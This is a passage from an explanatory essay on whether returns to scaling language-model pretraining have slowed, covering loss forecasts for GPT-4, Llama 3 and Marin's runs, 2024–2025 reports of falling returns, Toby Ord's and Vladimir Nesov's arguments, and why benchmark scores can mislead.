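OpenAI's successful forecast for GPT-4 used a formula with a floor, so the predicted loss curve flattens. Its success is therefore not evidence that straight lines extrapolate. The result covers only one model and one kind of text, code, which is unusually predictable.

### Llama 3 and the Marin runs

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used smaller training runs to predict the best size for its largest model of that year. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters at compute budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. The researchers found the best model size at each budget by Hoffmann's method, then fitted a power law to the best number of training tokens, which grew as C^0.53, where C is the compute budget. Extrapolating to the largest model's budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters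 and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens.

That extrapolation, by a factor of 3,800, was used to choose the model's size, not to predict its loss. At larger compute budgets, the curves of loss against model size also became flatter around their minimum. The flagship would therefore have performed about as well with a somewhat different split of compute between model size and training data, so its success is only weak evidence for the exact exponent.

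Meta also tested a forecast of accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The researchers fitted a straight line relating training compute to the probability that the ladder models gave to correct answers. They then converted that probability into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to both the ladder models and the older, larger Llama 2 models. The forecast slightly underestimated the flagship's accuracy. This argues against a sharp slowdown on that test, but the paper does not compare a forecast of the flagship's validation loss with a measured value. The missing comparison matters because Mlodozeniec and Frei found that long-range loss forecasts from this ladder are ambiguous.

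Later cases come from the open project Marin, whose Delphi forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss. The forecast was for a model with 25 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens with 10^23 FLOP. At a measured slope of 0.03 to 0.04, a 0.2% error in the loss corresponds to only 5% to 7% of the compute, much less than the spread between plausible fits. Marin also released the checkpoints, several of them from runs repeated with different random seeds, so outsiders can check how much the loss varies between seeds.

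In May 2026, the project's leader, Percy Liang, reported a second test in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. The test used a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Here, 16 billion of the model's 129 billion parameters are active for any one token. The team had registered a predicted loss of 2.252 about a month earlier, and the finished run's loss was lower.

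The table sets these cases side by side.

| Forecast | Distance beyond the fitted runs | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, loss | About 100-fold in compute | Slight departure, if any | No figure for the departure; data fixed at 300 billion tokens |
| Gopher, loss | About 40-fold in parameters | Noticeable departure | Data fixed, so the model was under-trained |
| GPT-4, loss on code | 10,000-fold in compute | "High accuracy" | No error figure; compute, size and data undisclosed |
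| Llama 3 405B, benchmark accuracy | 3,800-fold in compute | Slight underestimate | No forecast of the flagship's loss |
| Delphi, loss | 300-fold in compute | Within 0.2% | 10^23 FLOP is far below frontier scale |

Companies choose which forecasts to publish, and outsiders don't know how many failed. The published successes are also not typical of the standard formula, Hoffmann's two-resource law. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tests that law on held-out runs and finds that its loss forecasts get worse as the gap in compute widens. The models at the centre of the dispute over slowing are larger than any in the table.

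### Reports of falling returns in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that the next generation of models was falling short of expectations. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects these accounts from unnamed employees. OpenAI's Orion had reportedly matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but by the end it had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was reportedly improving more slowly than its developers expected, and Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus because its performance did not justify its size and cost.

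The employees attributed the slowing to a shortage of good text. OpenAI had tried training Orion partly on text generated by other models, but this made Orion too similar to those models. A shortage of good text can flatten a loss curve by itself, as repeated data does.

Company leaders disputed the reports, or at least the headlines. Dario Amodei said Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off, though he added that progress could stop at any time. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that there was no wall. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, was closer to the sceptics, saying that the age of scaling had given way to one of discovery. Amodei and Altman had products and investors to protect, and the unnamed employees in the reports spoke of "performance" and expectations rather than loss. Neither side offered a measurement relevant to the loss curve.

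The story about Orion is also roughly what an unbroken law would produce. If GPT-3 used 3×10^23 FLOP, GPT-4 a hundred times as much and Orion ten times as much again, and all three followed Hoffmann's original law, the loss would fall by 0.13 nats from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but by only 0.04 from GPT-4 to Orion. A quarter of the way through training, Orion would have matched GPT-4, at about 1.80 nats against 1.81. In practice its loss at that point would be a little higher, because the learning rate would not yet have decayed. The rest of training would lower the loss by only another 0.02. A real slowdown would have produced a similar story, so the anecdote does not distinguish between the two. It mainly shows that employees expected a much smaller increase in compute to bring another improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

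OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many observers found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told the newsletter he believed OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Each GPT before GPT-5 had used roughly a hundred times more pretraining compute than the last. Continuing that pattern would have put GPT-5, released that summer, near 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch estimates that it used less than GPT-4.5.

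Transformer attributes the pause to two causes unrelated to the loss curve. The first is a shortage of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, which it also needed for its customers and experiments, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have required at least 200,000, probably many more. The second is that companies had found a cheaper way to improve their models. In reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning, a pretrained model practises on problems with checkable answers and learns to work through them at length. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, argued that pretraining was only on hold until the returns to reasoning training fell to the same level.

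GPT-4.5 was at a disadvantage in that comparison because OpenAI had not given it reasoning training. A commenter in the online discussion *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimated its pretraining compute at about 3×10^26 FLOP, assuming three months on 100,000 chips at 40% of their capacity. According to the same comment, the best common servers until 2025 had enough memory to run long reasoning on models of one to three trillion parameters, and much larger models had to wait for newer machines. So a large model could have had a lower loss and still been a worse product.

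Grok 4 was a better example for the sceptics, because xAI had put more into its pretraining than any competitor and did give it reasoning training. Transformer notes that reviewers did not judge it clearly better than smaller rivals. However, estimates of its compute range from about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, and some observers blame its performance on a less efficient training recipe, which would shift the loss curve upward at every scale.

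### Three claims about slowing

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, separates three claims that the dispute had run together:

- the scaling law, which relates compute, data and model size to the loss on text drawn from the same source as the training data;
- the growth of training compute, the factor by which developers enlarge the pretraining of their best models each year;
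- the value of scaling, the practical benefit from each tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

Ord thinks the scaling law may well hold, and he would not be surprised if the loss curve had no kink. But he estimates that yearly growth in pretraining compute fell from more than tenfold to less than threefold. He also thinks that each tenfold increase in compute now brings less benefit than it did, and that pretraining's contribution to AI progress has roughly halved since the years before GPT-4.

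People often cite evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. OpenAI's decision to pretrain GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 is evidence about growth in compute, but it does not show what loss GPT-5 would have reached with more. Its decision to withdraw GPT-4.5 soon after release is evidence about value, which includes the price of running a very large model for millions of users. A checked forecast like OpenAI's for GPT-4 is evidence about the scaling law, but it does not show whether the next run is worth buying.

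Any power law has diminishing returns, so each tenfold increase in compute can bring a smaller improvement than the last even when the law holds exactly. In Hoffmann's law, each tenfold increase lowers the loss, in nats, by about 30% less than the one before. On a log-log plot, a straight line with a slope of 0.05 gives a reduction about 11% smaller at each step. Ord's own account, in which halving the error takes a million times more compute, describes that same straight line.

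Ord suggests a second mechanism, which the scaling law leaves out by definition. Developers trained first on the best text, including nearly all published books, and what remains is closer to comments from internet forums. The loss on held-out text from the new mix could keep falling as the law predicts while the model learned less of what users pay for. Researchers who kept the test text fixed would see that each improvement took more training, but they might miss this if the test text changed with the training data.

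Late reductions in the loss may make a model more useful than early ones do, though nobody has measured the size of this effect. Wang and colleagues found that models learn rare and context-dependent tokens last, and these may matter more for difficult work than the common words learned first. If so, a reduction of 0.01 nats near the floor could help more than a reduction of 0.1 nats did at the start, and a bend in the loss curve would exaggerate the slowdown in usefulness.

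### Nesov's objection

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, disputes the claim about growth. He argues that pretraining is scaling slowly but has not been slowing down, and that compute will keep growing at a steady pace until about 2028. He thinks pretraining seemed to stall because, at the end of 2024, no public model had used much more pretraining compute than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI pretrained in 2022. In his account, progress then looked fast in 2025 because of reasoning training, a different kind of scaling.

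By his account, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, were the first models to use extra pretraining to improve capability rather than lower costs. He estimates that they used 8 to 15 times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Models of 2028 to 2030 might use 900 times as much. After that, he expects growth to slow unless some AI company earns around a trillion dollars a year. He does not expect the supply of text to be an obstacle until after 2026, since companies had years to prepare and can train on the same text more times.

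These figures are inferences from chips and data centres, not company disclosures. They imply growth close to Ord's figure of less than threefold a year, since 900-fold over the six to eight years after 2022 is 2.3-fold to 3.1-fold a year. Ord calls this pace a decline because he compares it with the years before GPT-4, when compute grew more than tenfold annually, while Nesov measures from GPT-4 onward and sees a steady rate. Ord himself says that he and Nesov disagree less than readers might think.

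They do differ over the value of the compute, which depends heavily on the shape of the loss curve. Starting from 2×10^25 FLOP, a 900-fold increase would lower the loss by about 29% on a straight line with a slope of 0.05, but by less than 5% on Hoffmann's law with its floor of 1.69 nats.

Epoch researcher You expected in 2025 that no new run of 10^27 FLOP would arrive before 2027. Other Epoch researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the release alone cannot confirm that prediction, because a company can improve a model in several ways besides increasing pretraining compute.

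### Benchmark scores and capability indices

Most claims that scaling has slowed rest on benchmarks, sets of test questions scored from 0 to 100%. A model's score follows an S-shaped curve as its loss falls, like the curve Meta fitted for Llama 3. If the loss on the correct answers falls in equal steps, accuracy might go 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%, 98%. Someone watching only the accuracy would see progress speed up and then slow sharply, although the loss fell by the same amount each time.

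This curve hides progress at both ends. Marin explains that the accuracy of its Delphi models stays near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, while the probabilities they assign to the right answers improve smoothly. At the other end, GPT-4 scored 96.3% on ARC Challenge, 11 points more than GPT-3.5's 85.2%, so its successors can gain at most 3.7 points, however low their loss.

Scores can also bend in ways the loss does not. On Hindsight Neglect, a task designed to expose errors that worsen as models grow, OpenAI found that accuracy fell with size among smaller models but rose again with GPT-4. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on the coding test HumanEval, grouping the problems by difficulty. The forecast worked well for most groups, but GPT-4 scored below it on the easiest.

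This misled researchers in 2020. They noted that doubling a model's size had raised its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by only 1.5%, and argued that ever larger hardware and datasets were not the way forward. GPT-3 then scored 76%, eight points above the previous record. It scored 86% when Brown and colleagues put a few solved examples before each question. Its parameters had not changed, so the second gain did not come from a lower pretraining loss.

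Capability indices combine many benchmarks on one scale, so they reach a ceiling later than any single test. But they score finished products, which also depend on reasoning training, the tools around the model and the amount of computation used per answer. OpenAI built its reasoning model o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 did better at hard problems because it spent more computation on each one. An index would show a jump from GPT-4o to o1, but the pretraining loss shows none. An index would also rank GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining compute, so between these two models the score would fall as pretraining compute rose.

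An index can therefore stay smooth despite a break in the loss if reasoning training makes up the difference, and it can stall while the loss falls as predicted. To detect a bend, researchers need to measure the loss on the same held-out text for models trained with the same recipe.

### Loss curves for models of 2025 and 2026

No curve of loss against compute appears to be public for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 or the other leading models of 2025 and 2026, though one may appear in the many technical reports from smaller developers. Companies commonly keep such data private. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord writes that they also often treat data on the reinforcement learning curves of their best models as confidential.

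Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) introduces a model with a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any one token. The company describes a "scaling-focused framework" for its pretraining decisions. It also reports a long stretch of steady improvement on a logarithmic scale, but credits this to reinforcement learning, so the improvement is not evidence about pretraining loss.

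The most complete public curves therefore come from open projects. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register performance forecasts before large training runs began, and that it hoped others would do the same. Marin has done this for its recent runs, and anyone can check the forecasts. But its scale of 10^23 FLOP is no longer at the frontier, since it is about 1/3,000 of the compute estimated for GPT-4.5.
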